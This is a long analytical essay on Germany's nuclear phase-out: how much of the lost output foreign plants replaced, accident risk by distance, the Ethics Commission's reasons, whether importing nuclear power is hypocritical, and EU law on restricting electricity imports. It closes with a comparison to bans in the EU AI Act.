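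There is some evidence that the closures contributed to the growth of renewables. After the 2011 decision, the government raised its renewable target for 2020 from 30 to 35 percent of electricity. Jarvis and colleagues tested how their results would change if the closures had caused that entire increase, adding 30 TWh of renewable output by 2017. Their estimate of the extra output from fossil plants fell by only about 5 TWh a year, and their estimate of the social cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They considered 30 TWh an upper limit because German renewables received guaranteed prices whether or not the reactors were running.

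*The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, takes the opposite approach and assumes that renewables and trade contributed nothing. It assigns 98 percent of the replacement to coal and 2 percent to gas, which implies a leakage rate of zero. The shares come from an earlier hourly analysis of the German grid, and the report applies them to every year from 2011 to 2023. A leakage rate of zero is hard to reconcile with studies that model trade, all of which find that foreign plants supplied a substantial part of the replacement.

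The share for trade in Loreck and colleagues' comparison isn't a leakage rate either, because it includes changes that would have happened even if every German reactor had kept running. They point out that Scandinavia had little rain in 2010 and bought German power, then had very heavy rain in 2011 and sold its surplus hydroelectricity to Germany. They think this explains a large part of the fall in Germany's export surplus.

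### Average and marginal supply

Much of the political argument has been about whether French and Czech reactors replaced the German ones. Buying more electricity from a country with many reactors doesn't necessarily make those reactors produce more.

Suppose French reactors are running at their full 40 gigawatts, while wind farms and dams add 7 gigawatts and gas plants 3. Germany then closes a one-gigawatt reactor and buys one more gigawatt from France. Because the French reactors are already at their limit, the gas plants raise their output from 3 to 4 gigawatts. An analyst who multiplies the extra import by France's average generation mix will count nearly 0.8 gigawatts of it as nuclear power, although the marginal supply in that hour, which provides the extra gigawatt, is entirely gas.

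Matthes, Harthan and Loreck (2011), in *Atomstrom aus Frankreich?* ("Nuclear power from France?"), applied this reasoning within weeks of the first closures. Their Öko-Institut analysis for the environmental group WWF put the running cost of a reactor at about €10 per megawatt-hour, compared with about €30 for efficient lignite plants and €40 to €70 for hard coal and efficient gas plants. If French reactors had had power to spare, and the lines had had room for it, German buyers would have wanted it before the closures too, so the closures gave them no new reason to prefer it.

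Hourly data from those weeks on French exports and nuclear output also showed no sign that French reactors had produced more to supply Germany. Imports from the Czech Republic rose by about 1,000 megawatts after the closures but had fallen back by early April. Matthes and colleagues concluded that the additional power came from hard coal and gas plants in France and the Netherlands and, for a time, from Czech lignite plants. Some of the electricity imported through France may have been generated in Belgium or the Netherlands.

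Germany still had enough power stations of its own. Matthes and colleagues estimated that it had 5,000 to 8,000 megawatts in reserve that spring, even with almost half its nuclear capacity offline. It imported more because foreign plants were cheaper than the German plants that stood idle. The federal environment agency (UBA 2011) also attributed the rise in imports mainly to prices, and noted that neighbouring countries' reactors come early in the European merit order.

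The trade figures for March 2011 are less useful for estimating the leakage rate. Imports were about 2,000 megawatts higher in the second half of the month than in the first, and exports were about 4,000 megawatts lower. Lost exports therefore made up about two-thirds of the shift, which import statistics alone would miss. But the combined change of about 6,000 megawatts was larger than the roughly 5,000 megawatts of reactors that the government had just taken off the grid, so other causes must have contributed. According to Loreck and colleagues, Germany usually moved from exporting in winter to importing in summer at that time of year.

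Loreck and colleagues later checked the whole of 2011 and found that additional imports from France amounted to about 1 percent of German electricity production. French reactors did not produce more to supply them, and much of the power just passed through Germany to Switzerland.

All this suggests that the leakage rate for nuclear electricity, as opposed to electricity in general, was close to zero. Most of the 14 to 17 TWh of nuclear power in Germany's 2025 imports probably came from reactors that would have produced the same amount anyway, with the output going to other buyers.

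The argument fails in hours when a foreign reactor has reduced its output because electricity prices are too low. Closing a German reactor could then lead the foreign one to generate more. Such hours become more likely as solar power grows, so the findings from 2011 may apply less well today. Over decades, higher prices could also encourage neighbouring countries to keep old reactors open or build new ones. Studies that assume a fixed set of power plants can't measure this effect.

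### Which foreign plants ran more?

Europe-wide models can address this question directly because they simulate power plants both in Germany and abroad. *Auswirkungen eines vorzeitigen Ausstiegs aus der Kernenergie* (Beck, Michels and colleagues, 2011), an analysis by the consultancy BET, compared the longer reactor lifetimes agreed in 2010 with an exit by 2017. In the model's short-run results, German hard coal and gas plants replaced about two-thirds of the lost output, and changes in trade covered about a third. The additional foreign electricity came mostly from coal and gas plants that had been running below capacity. Foreign reactors contributed little or nothing because the model had them running as much as possible in both scenarios.

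Beck and colleagues also expected Germany to become a net importer early in the decade, with imports of up to 3 percent of demand. Instead, its export surplus grew. This doesn't refute their estimate of leakage, because cheap coal or faster growth in wind power can raise German exports whether or not the reactors close.

*Cross-border impacts of nuclear phase-out policies on the European power system* (Vargas Aranda, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) finds a larger effect for 2030. It simulates that year in 36 countries under 34 sets of weather conditions. It compares a Europe where Germany and Belgium have no reactors with one where each has kept 4 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, which for Germany means its last three plants.

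In the model, those German reactors would produce about 26 TWh a year. They would displace 14.3 TWh from other plants in Germany, and the other 11.6 TWh would reduce imports and increase exports. This implies that closing the reactors has a leakage rate of about 45 percent, the share of their output replaced by higher imports and lower exports. For Belgium, a smaller country with strong connections to its neighbours, the rate is above 50 percent.

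Keeping the reactors open would cut European power-sector emissions by 16.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, and 44 percent of the cut would occur outside Germany and Belgium. Poland and Italy would burn less coal and gas because they could import cheaper power. The Netherlands would burn less gas for export. Switzerland, Norway and Sweden are well connected to Germany, but their emissions would hardly change because they have few fossil plants to turn down.

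In the model, France, Britain and Denmark would all be worse off if Germany and Belgium had kept their reactors, because they would sell less electricity abroad, and at a lower price. Their power producers and grid operators would lose more than their consumers would gain.

Vargas Aranda and colleagues work or have worked at the CEA, the French state's atomic energy commission, while environmental groups that oppose nuclear power paid for the Öko-Institut's reports. The two sides disagree about whether the closures were wise, but both find that foreign fossil plants generated most of the extra electricity. Their agreement makes the finding more credible than either group's research would alone.

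The estimates of 19, 33 and 45 percent differ partly because they cover different periods. In the early 2010s Germany had many coal plants that could produce more. By 2030 it will have fewer, and better cross-border connections will make it easier to use foreign plants. The methods also differ, since Vargas Aranda and colleagues modelled keeping reactors open in two countries at once. They advise reading their results as trends rather than forecasts. The leakage rate of a nuclear exit therefore rises when a country has fewer spare plants of its own or when its neighbours can deliver more.

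### The closures of 2023

Germany's last three reactors ran for three and a half months past their original closing date, which provides a small, more recent test. *Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Glynos and Scharf, 2024) uses models of the European market to compare this extension with closure on the original date. In the models, the extension reduced gas-fired generation in Europe by 2.9 TWh, including 1.6 TWh in Germany, and lowered average German electricity prices by almost €9 per megawatt-hour.

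About 1.3 TWh of the gas-fired power that the reactors displaced would have come from other countries. The reactors produced 6.7 TWh in 2023 before they closed, by Núñez-Mujica and colleagues' count, so the displaced foreign gas power equaled about 19 percent of their output. Coal plants elsewhere in Europe probably ran less too, so the full leakage rate was likely higher. The period was unusual, though, because gas prices were high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

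The last three reactors produced 34.7 TWh in 2022. If net imports replaced 19 to 45 percent of that output, in line with the earlier estimates, closing the reactors would raise German net imports by roughly 7 to 16 TWh a year. That is less than a third of the 52.5 TWh by which the trade balance shifted between 2022 and 2024. Most of the rest probably came from the end of the energy crisis, which had temporarily raised German exports.

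### The European cap on emissions

A fossil plant that runs more because a reactor has closed emits more carbon dioxide, but total European emissions may not rise by the same amount. Power plants and factories in the EU must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the EU limits how many allowances it issues. If coal plants need more of them, the price rises until someone else in the system cuts back. Beck and colleagues estimated that the exit would add about 43 million tonnes a year to German power-sector emissions up to 2020 and raise the allowance price by €1.50 to €3 a tonne, without increasing the European total. Matthes and colleagues and UBA also concluded that the total would not rise. Some studies nevertheless count the additional German emissions as a climate cost. Jarvis and colleagues put them at 36.3 million tonnes a year, and Núñez-Mujica and colleagues at about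 730 million tonnes over thirteen years. Under a completely rigid cap, these emissions would be offset in other countries and industries and would not add to warming, but the real cap is less rigid. Since 2019 the EU has moved surplus allowances into a reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled some of them, so additional emissions can leave fewer allowances to cancel. Governments can also set a looser cap in future if allowances become expensive. The cap also does not protect people who live near coal plants that run more. Deaths from the plants' smoke make up most of the social cost that Jarvis and colleagues attribute to the closures.

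## Why Germany closed its reactors and whether imports undercut the reasons

Germany closed its reactors chiefly to prevent a catastrophic accident. When the last three shut in April 2023, environment minister Steffi Lemke said the exit would make the country safer and avoid more nuclear waste, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany will complete nuclear phase-out as planned but technology's risks remain*. The commission that advised the government in 2011 also argued that nobody may impose such a hazard on other people, and that a successful exit would influence other countries. Importing nuclear power could undercut these reasons by exposing Germany to the danger again, or by making German buyers partly responsible for it elsewhere.

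### The Ethics Commission of 2011

The fullest official statement of the reasons is *Germany's energy transition* (2011), by the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply. Merkel appointed the commission after Fukushima, and it worked for eight weeks. Its 17 members included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a trade union leader and a chemical industry executive. The report says that people's perception of nuclear risks had changed since Fukushima, though the risks themselves had not. The accident had happened in a high-tech country, and for weeks nobody could say how it would end. It had also begun with an event the reactors' designers had not planned for, which showed that official risk calculations depend on assumptions that can be false.

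The members disagreed about how to judge such a risk. Engineers usually multiply the damage an accident would do by its probability. By that formula, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million casualties is as bad as 100 certain casualties. Some members rejected this kind of calculation for nuclear energy. They argued that nobody can put a limit on how far the damage from the worst accident would spread or how long it would last, and that nobody has the right to ask others to bear that risk. Other members thought every energy source carries risks, so a society should compare those risks. They accepted that the comparison might favour nuclear power in another country or at another time.

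Both groups concluded that Germany should stop using its reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them, and that it had such sources. The commission stressed that people could agree with this without opposing nuclear energy in principle, so its common position was a judgment about Germany and its alternatives. Only some members held that nuclear power is unacceptable everywhere.

### What the commission wrote about imports

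The Ethics Commission foresaw that Germany might replace its own nuclear power with imported nuclear power. "Buying additional power from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries", it wrote, "contradicts the basic principle of a responsible withdrawal". It also expected that Germany could manage the exit without such imports.

That passage comes from a list of six easy answers that the commission thought would not be enough by themselves. The others were burning more fossil fuel, building renewables even faster, rationing electricity, letting prices rise, and having the state dictate what people do without. The commission expected fossil fuels, especially gas, to fill part of the gap, so it did not reject all six outright.

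It didn't object to trade in general either. It thought Germany would be "ill-advised to strive for complete self-sufficiency" in electricity, and considered imports a problem only if they worked against the country's energy targets. It was more worried that Germany might buy power from foreign reactors that didn't meet the standards of the country's Reactor Safety Commission, and it wanted stricter common safety rules in Europe to prevent this.

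Together, these passages permit ordinary trade, including any nuclear power that comes with it, but rule out a plan to replace German reactors with foreign ones. By that standard, Germany has mostly done what the commission asked, because foreign reactors probably produced little or none of the replacement power. It has fallen short of the hope that it would not need nuclear imports, although it is debatable whether Germany needs them, since German buyers import mainly because the power is cheaper.

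When the reactors' owners challenged the 2011 phase-out law, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) described Parliament's aim as removing, as quickly and fully as possible, the risk that remains even at a well-run reactor. The court acknowledged that foreign reactors near the border still endanger Germany, but it held that the law was suitable because suitability depends mainly on what a law achieves at home. This test is easy to pass, since German courts ask only whether a law could help achieve its purpose. The court found the exit constitutional but did not decide whether it was worthwhile.

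The owners also accused parliament of contradicting itself, because it had reversed the 2010 extension within months without new evidence of danger. The court replied that whether to accept a very unlikely risk of enormous damage is a political decision, which parliament may revise when public attitudes change. But it added that a change in public mood alone will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys investments made in good faith.

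### How accident risk falls with distance

Whether closing German reactors protects Germans depends on how far fallout travels. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, simulated severe accidents at all of the roughly 440 civilian reactors then in operation. They assumed each would release as much radioactive material as Chernobyl did in 1986, adjusted for the reactor's size. They then used a global weather model, with grid cells about 100 kilometres wide, to simulate how the winds and rain of 2005 would have moved the material. They spread each release over the whole year so that the result would reflect all kinds of weather.

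They mainly tracked caesium-137, which takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity and can make land unusable for decades. It travels on fine particles that stay in the air for about a week. On average, only 8 percent of it came down within 50 kilometres of the reactor, and half travelled more than 1,000 kilometres.

Distance still offers protection, because the distant fallout is spread over a far larger area. The table shows the caesium from a Chernobyl-sized release divided by the area of each ring around the reactor, in kilobecquerels per square metre, a measure of radioactivity on the ground.

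| Distance from the reactor | Share of the caesium | Average deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 km | 8% | about 870 |
| 50 to 500 km | 22% | about 24 |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 20% | about 7 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 km | 25% | about 2 |

Lelieveld and colleagues counted land as contaminated at 40 kilobecquerels or more. The average deposit falls below that level somewhere in the second ring, but real fallout is patchy because wind carries more of it in some directions and rain washes more of it out in some places. Parts of southern Germany, well over 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, exceeded the threshold after the accident there.

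To turn deposits into a yearly risk, the researchers estimated how often such accidents happen. They counted four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 years of reactor operation, or one per 3,625 reactor-years. They lowered this rate to one in 5,000 because the count came just after an accident. If an accident at some reactor would leave an average of 80 kilobecquerels on a particular town, that reactor adds 80/40 × 1/5,000, or 0.04 percent a year, to the town's risk. Its total risk is the sum across all reactors. Southwestern Germany, between Stuttgart and Cologne, had the greatest human exposure risk in Western Europe.

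Switching off all 17 German reactors in the model cut expected caesium fallout in Germany by about half, but it was still the third highest of any country, after France and Belgium. Leaving the German reactors running and switching off those in France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Czech Republic instead reduced the risk to Germany even further. Germany's 17 reactors contributed so much of the expected fallout, even though France alone had 58, because they were close.

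The estimates of absolute risk are probably too high. Fukushima released much less caesium than Chernobyl, and if it is the better guide to future accidents, the estimates could fall by a factor of about seven. Counting Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident would lower them too. But these corrections apply equally to German and foreign reactors, so they don't change the halving of the risk.

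The halving depends on all reactors of the same size being equally dangerous. If German reactors were safer than the average French or Belgian one, closing them removed less than half of the risk. The halving is also for the closure of the whole fleet. The last three reactors had about a fifth of the fleet's capacity, so closing them in 2023 removed very roughly a tenth of the original risk.

### The reactors near the border

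Seven nuclear sites in neighbouring countries lie less than 100 kilometres from Germany, according to BfS, the federal office for radiation protection. Cattenom in France is little more than 10 kilometres from the border. Tihange in Belgium and Temelín in the Czech Republic are each about 60 kilometres away, and Doel, near Antwerp, is just over 100. In a statement published by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, BfS president Inge Paulini called the exit "a clear safety gain for Germany" but said the country must stay prepared for accidents abroad.

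In 2012 inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the steel pressure vessels of two Belgian reactors, Tihange 2 and Doel 3. In April 2016 Germany's environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, asked Belgium to take both reactors offline until experts had settled the safety questions. The Belgian regulator refused. In September 2017 authorities in and around Aachen, a German city near the Belgian border, began offering residents free iodine tablets to keep at home.

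The tablets protect against iodine-131, another product of reactor accidents, but not against caesium. The thyroid gland absorbs both radioactive and ordinary iodine, so if someone takes a large amount of ordinary iodine at the right time, the gland will absorb little of the radioactive kind. This helps because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days and delivers much of its radiation dose in the first weeks.

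Belgium closed Doel 3 in September 2022 and Tihange 2 in January 2023 under its own phase-out law. Germany had no power to order the closures. Germany had also weakened its case, because the fuel factory at Lingen had supplied Belgian reactors while Hendricks was asking Belgium to shut two of them down.

### Do imports bring the accident risk back?

Importing electricity does not bring back the accident risk that Germany removed by closing its reactors. A reactor at the French plant in Cattenom poses the same risk to the nearby Saarland whether its power is used in Germany or France. Imports would add to the risk only if German demand led neighbours to run more reactors, or to run them for longer.

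In the short run, German demand mostly doesn't make foreign reactors run more, because they generally run as much as they can anyway. Even when it does make one run a little more, the danger hardly changes, because a reactor at 80 percent of capacity contains about as much radioactive material as one at 95 percent.

Over decades the effect could be larger, since higher prices may help owners keep old reactors open. But Germany's nuclear imports in 2025 equalled the output of only one or two reactors. Even if all of that power came from reactors that would otherwise have closed, the imports would have kept roughly one or two reactors open abroad, compared with the 17 that Germany closed.

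The exit therefore made Germany safer but did not remove the nuclear risk. Lemke acknowledged this in 2023, when she named neighbours' ageing reactors and war damage to reactors in Ukraine among the remaining dangers. To reduce the risk further, a German government would have to persuade its neighbours, and blocking imports would do little to help.

### Nuclear waste

The exit stopped Germany's power reactors from producing more spent fuel, but the country still has to store and dispose of the existing waste. The Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) counts 16 interim stores for high-level waste. Disposal will cost about €170 billion by 2100, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power*, and Germany would have to pay most of that even if it had kept its reactors.

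The Ethics Commission said that guarding dangerous waste for several millennia would be a heavy burden on later generations. It considered Germany's duty to dispose of its waste domestically beyond dispute. Electricity imports don't conflict with that duty, because France, for example, remains responsible for the spent fuel from its reactors.

The commission's argument about later generations is harder to confine to Germany, since people born near a French repository in 500 years will have no more say than people born near a German one. Reactors produce roughly 3 tonnes of spent fuel per terawatt-hour, so Germany's nuclear imports in 2025 correspond to 40 to 50 tonnes. If the reactors would have produced the same power for other customers, German buyers did not add to the waste, though they still benefited from electricity whose waste others must manage.

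The commission also worried that civilian nuclear programmes spread the materials and knowledge for nuclear weapons. It concluded that countries could fully prevent this only by replacing nuclear energy altogether. Buying French electricity has little bearing on that concern. The enrichment plant at Gronau matters far more, because the technology that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.

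### Responsibility for other people's risk

German reactors endangered people in other countries, just as French and Belgian reactors endanger Germans. The phase-out ended the risk that Germany imposed on Danes, Austrians and others who had never voted for it, and importing electricity does not bring that risk back.

But imports create a different problem. The Ethics Commission argued that societies overvalue a dangerous technology when the people who profit from it are not liable for accidents. It quoted the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had compared the nuclear industry with the banks: a system that "socialises losses and privatises gains is doomed to mismanage risk". A factory in Hamburg that buys French nuclear power benefits from the cheap electricity, while people around the French plant live with the hazard and the French state would pay much of the cost of an accident.

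Imports weaken this reason more than the other three. A German who thinks nobody may ask others to live beside a reactor cannot consistently be indifferent to buying power from reactors beside other people's homes. Imports are less of a problem for the commission members who wanted to compare risks, since they accepted that another country might reasonably choose nuclear power. If French voters have accepted their reactors, German customers are not forcing a hazard on them. But that defence does not cover the Luxembourgers living just across the border from Cattenom, who had no say.

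### An example to other countries

The Ethics Commission predicted that a successful exit would have "a huge impact in other countries". It hoped in particular to refute the idea that protecting the climate requires nuclear power. Most of Germany's neighbours have since moved in the opposite direction:

- **Belgium** repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. By then it had already agreed to keep Doel 4 and Tihange 3 running until 2035.
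- **France** dropped its plan to cut nuclear power to half of its electricity in 2023, and it intends to build new reactors.
- **The Czech Republic** signed a contract in June 2025 for two more reactors at Dukovany.
- **Switzerland** banned new reactors after a referendum in 2017, but in August 2025 its government proposed lifting the ban.
- **The Netherlands** plans new reactors, and **Poland** plans its first.
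- **Denmark**, which had ruled out nuclear power in 1985, announced in May 2025 that it would study small modern reactors.

Austria and Luxembourg still oppose nuclear power, but they did so long before 2011. Even the Swiss decision to phase out reactors is weak evidence of German influence, because the Swiss government announced it in May 2011, days before Germany announced its own, and both governments were reacting to Fukushima.

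Germany's ministers tried to persuade other countries to turn away from nuclear power, as well as setting an example. Before the last closures, the federal environment ministry (BMUV) wrote in a twelve-point plan that nuclear power abroad was not in Germany's interest, least of all new reactors built with state support in the EU. Several neighbours are now planning to build such reactors.

Germany's imports probably had little to do with these reversals, many of which followed the gas crisis of 2022, when Germany was still a large net exporter of electricity. European Business Magazine attributes the renewed interest in Sweden and Poland to nuclear power's low emissions and dependable output. Most neighbours had their own reasons, though Germany's imports since 2023 have given opponents of the exit a useful talking point.

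This reason has largely failed as a prediction so far. The commission's related hope that other countries would copy Germany's expansion of renewables was more accurate. Wind and solar power have since grown rapidly around the world, though falling costs would have encouraged that even if Germany had kept its reactors.

### Is it hypocritical to import nuclear power?

Critics of the exit often say that Germany rejects nuclear power at home and then buys it from France. As an argument, the charge runs roughly like this:

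1. Germany closed its reactors because it considers nuclear power unacceptable.
2. A country that considers an activity unacceptable should not knowingly benefit from it elsewhere.
3. Germany knowingly imports nuclear power and benefits from it.
4. So Germany is violating its own principle.

The third premise is true. Nuclear was the largest source of Germany's imported electricity in 2024 and 2025, and the buyers gain from lower prices, so the argument depends on the first two premises.

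Defenders can reply that buying electricity from a shared grid is different from running a reactor. An operator decides whether the hazard exists and how well to control it, while a German buyer on the exchange receives electricity from mixed sources and cannot refuse the nuclear part. This reply works well against the first premise, because parliament judged that Germany should not create the hazard on its own territory when it had alternatives, not that nuclear power was unacceptable everywhere. Similarly, a town may close its waste incinerator because of the smoke and still buy heat from a regional network that includes another town's incinerator.

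The reply is less convincing as a complete excuse. Individual buyers can't pick out the nuclear electricity, but the German government knows roughly how much there is and chose to stay in the market. The reply also doesn't justify the imports for people who think nuclear power is wrong anywhere, as some of the commission's members came close to saying.

The imports are small, at 3 to 4 percent of German electricity consumption. This is another common reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it mostly fails because a small amount makes an inconsistency less serious without removing it. It does rebut the separate claim that Germany merely moved its nuclear production to France, which would require far larger imports.

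A better reply is that Germany's purchases cause little or no extra nuclear production, so a German boycott would just send the electricity to other customers. This is true in most hours, and it is the best answer to anyone who judges the imports by their consequences. But higher earnings may keep some reactors open longer, as described above. And if reactors did not produce the extra power, mostly coal and gas plants did, so defenders who use this reply concede that the exit caused pollution abroad.

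It also does not fully answer the second premise, which is about benefiting. Most people think it is wrong to buy stolen goods even if the thief would easily have found another buyer. But this comparison is fair to Germany only if nuclear power is wrong in the way that theft is, and on the comparative view in the commission's report, it is not.

On balance, the charge of hypocrisy is fair against Germans who believe nobody should ever run a reactor but are content with the imports, though it mostly doesn't apply to the reasons parliament gave for the phase-out. Even where the charge is fair, it doesn't show that Germany should have kept its reactors, since the country could also become consistent by refusing the imports.

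The fuel factory at Lingen is harder to defend than the electricity imports. Germany can't separate nuclear power from the rest of the electricity it imports, but fuel rods go to a known reactor, and parliament could have banned their manufacture. Foreign factories might then have supplied the same reactors, so the argument that a ban would change little still has some force, but the argument that Germany isn't taking part in the hazard is much weaker.

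### The best case for each side

Supporters of the exit can point out that it greatly reduced the risk of a disaster that could have made parts of a densely populated country uninhabitable. In simulations by Lelieveld and colleagues, a severe accident in Western Europe contaminates an average of 165,000 square kilometres, home to 28 million people. War has since added a danger few people considered in 2011. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, notes that missile strikes have forced staff to evacuate at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine and Bushehr in Iran, and that a drone badly damaged the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor in February 2025. Closing a reactor doesn't remove its spent fuel, but the fuel cools over time, and a shut reactor can't have the same kind of accident as a running one.

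The Foundation also argues that nuclear power is the most expensive way to make electricity. That is a good argument against building new reactors, but a much weaker one for closing old reactors, because their owners had already paid for them and could run them cheaply.

Critics of the exit also make a weak argument about prices, because it relies on a single month. In spring 2026, European Business Magazine reported that German power for delivery in May cost about four times as much as French power, and attributed the gap to France's reactors. Those reactors do help to keep French prices down, but over the whole of 2025 German wholesale power cost only about one and a half times as much as French. The same article includes a more persuasive complaint from economy minister Katherina Reiche, who told the *Financial Times* that gas is "the only baseload supply I have left". Baseload supply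 is power that is available around the clock, and the exit did make Germany more dependent on gas when there is little wind or sun.

The critics' best argument is about coal. The Ethics Commission wanted reactors to run only until a less risky supply could replace them, yet hard coal replaced about half of the lost output up to 2017. The extra air pollution killed hundreds of people a year, even by Jarvis and colleagues' lower estimate. If each reactor had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a major accident each year, the high rate that Lelieveld and colleagues used, the eight reactors Germany closed in 2011 would have had one such accident every 625 years on average. To cause an average of 500 deaths a year, each accident would have to kill more than 300,000 people. Most estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll range from several thousand to several tens of thousands.

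Supporters can answer that deaths are not the only harm, since an accident could also force millions of people from their homes. The commission members who rejected multiplying damage by probability would also reject this calculation. Supporters can also say that burning the coal was a separate political choice, because Germany could have built renewables faster or closed coal plants first. But that last point helps the critics at least as much. If Germany could have closed its coal plants first, it could have avoided many of those deaths and still ended nuclear power later.

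## Banning production, banning use, and what the law allows

Germany could hardly have refused nuclear electricity from its neighbours. The phase-out binds companies that run reactors in Germany, while EU law protects the electricity trade between member states. A state that bans a class of AI may have more freedom to stop its companies from buying access to such AI abroad. Much depends on whether the ban covers making, selling or using a system.

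### Why Germany's ban stops at production

Parliament wanted to remove the danger of an accident at a German reactor, and a rule for reactor operators was enough to do that. The rule was also easy to enforce, because the authorities license every plant and know where each one is.

Governments usually start by regulating conduct on their own territory, where they can detect and punish violations cheaply, according to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold in *AI regulation*. Some companies then move the regulated activity to a country with looser rules and keep serving their old customers from there. Lancieri and colleagues call this evasion and consider it fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond by extending their rules to conduct abroad. Evasion is easier for a company that sells digital services than for one that depends on large physical assets.

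German utilities didn't evade the phase-out in this sense. They built no reactors across the border to supply their old customers.

A German ban on using nuclear power would also have been hard to enforce, because bids in the European electricity auction don't identify the type of plant. The government could have blocked trade with countries that run reactors, but that would probably have broken EU law. It could also have required suppliers to hold certificates showing where their power came from, as Austria did.

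### Can an EU state refuse nuclear power?

The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the *Almelo* case of 1994 that electricity counts as a good. Article 34 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids member states to restrict imports of goods from one another. Article 36 allows exceptions for aims such as public security and the protection of human life and health. To rely on an exception, a government must show that its measure serves the aim, goes no further than necessary and doesn't discriminate arbitrarily.

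A German ban on electricity from French nuclear plants would probably fail this test, because the hazard is at the plants, which a French regulator supervises and which would keep running for other customers. A court could also point out that labelling would inform buyers without stopping trade.

The best argument for such a ban is Article 194 of the same treaty, which preserves each state's right to choose its energy sources and the general structure of its supply. Germany exercised that right when it closed its reactors. But France has the same right, and in 2020 the Court upheld a state's right to choose nuclear power when it rejected Austria's challenge to British subsidies for the Hinkley Point C plant. EU market rules also require grid operators to offer traders at least 70 percent of the capacity of cross-border lines. The rules allow some exceptions, but none for nuclear power.

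The Court has accepted some barriers to the electricity trade on environmental grounds. In *PreussenElektra* (2001) it let Germany require utilities to buy renewable power from their own supply areas at fixed minimum prices. In *Ålands Vindkraft* (2014) it let Sweden deny its green certificates to a wind farm on Finland's Åland islands. However, both schemes favoured domestic renewables without blocking imports of foreign power. The Court doesn't appear to have ruled on whether a member state may refuse nuclear electricity from another, so any answer is a prediction.

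The province of Upper Austria, which owned land about 60 kilometres from the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, asked an Austrian court to order the operator to stop the plant's radiation from affecting that land. Austrian law ruled out such orders against plants with an Austrian licence but allowed them against plants licensed elsewhere. In 2009 the European Court of Justice held that this difference was unlawful discrimination under the Euratom Treaty, the EU's separate treaty on nuclear energy.

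Member states have more freedom to restrict electricity imports from countries outside the Union. Lithuania considers the Belarusian nuclear plant at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, unsafe, and in 2017 its parliament passed a law to keep the plant's electricity off the Lithuanian market. When the plant started up in November 2020, Lithuania's grid operator stopped commercial trade with Belarus. But the two countries' grids remained physically connected until February 2025, so power kept flowing. Lithuania also argued for months with Latvia, which still traded with Russia, about whether Belarusian power could reach the Baltic market through that trade.

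### Austria's nuclear-free electricity

Austria built a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf but never switched it on. Voters rejected it by 50.5 percent in a referendum in November 1978, and parliament banned nuclear power plants the following month. The ban has been part of the constitution since 1999. Like Germany's ban, it covers production, and Austria kept importing electricity from countries with reactors, including the Czech Republic.

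After the Fukushima accident, environmental groups pressed the Austrian government to end nuclear imports. The government instead agreed on a labelling system with the groups and the electricity companies. Since 2015, suppliers have had to use *guarantees of origin* to account for all the electricity they sell to final customers, and they may no longer describe any of it as of unknown origin.

A guarantee of origin is an electronic certificate for one megawatt-hour of electricity. It records which plant produced the electricity, when, and from what source. The producer may sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A supplier claims the megawatt-hour for its customers by cancelling the certificate in a register, which prevents anyone else from claiming it.

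Suppose an Austrian supplier sells 100 gigawatt-hours a year and buys all of it on the power exchange, including some from Czech reactors. The supplier buys 100,000 certificates from a Norwegian hydroelectric dam at €1 each and cancels them. It can then describe everything it sold as hydropower. The certificates cost €100,000, or about €3.50 a year for a household that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours.

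The purchase doesn't change what any power plant produces. The dam would have run anyway, and the Czech reactors sell the same amount at the same price. It only transfers the right to call the electricity hydropower. Norwegian customers whose suppliers cancel no certificates for them are assigned a *residual mix*, the electricity left after other buyers have claimed theirs. On paper, much of that mix is fossil and nuclear, although Norway has no nuclear power plants and produces nearly all its electricity from water and wind.

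Certificates also do not have to match the time when the electricity is used. A certificate from a solar farm in July can cover electricity that a household uses on a December night, when a reactor may well be supplying part of the power.

The Austrian rules don't forbid suppliers to use nuclear certificates, but a supplier that did would have to print the nuclear share on its bills, which few Austrian customers would welcome. The national supply mix published by the regulator, E-Control, shows no nuclear power. The system has therefore ended the sale of electricity labelled as nuclear, which is a real achievement for customers who don't want to knowingly pay for it. It also gives owners of renewable plants some extra income, but at €1 per megawatt-hour it is too little to affect many decisions about building new plants, and much of it goes to decades-old dams.

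Austria regulates what suppliers may claim about electricity but does not restrict the electricity itself. A ban on use would have to change what people buy, and no EU state has banned the use of nuclear power from another member state.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than Austria's labels by forbidding both the sale and use of some kinds of AI. Article 5, as adopted, prohibits eight practices, and the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. These practices include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

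For seven of the eight, the Act prohibits three things:

- *Placing on the market* means making a system available in the Union for the first time.
- *Putting into service* means supplying it to a customer for first use, or starting to use one's own system, in the Union.
- *Use* has its ordinary meaning, though the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

The eighth ban covers only use. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as searching for a kidnapping victim, but companies may still make and sell the equipment.

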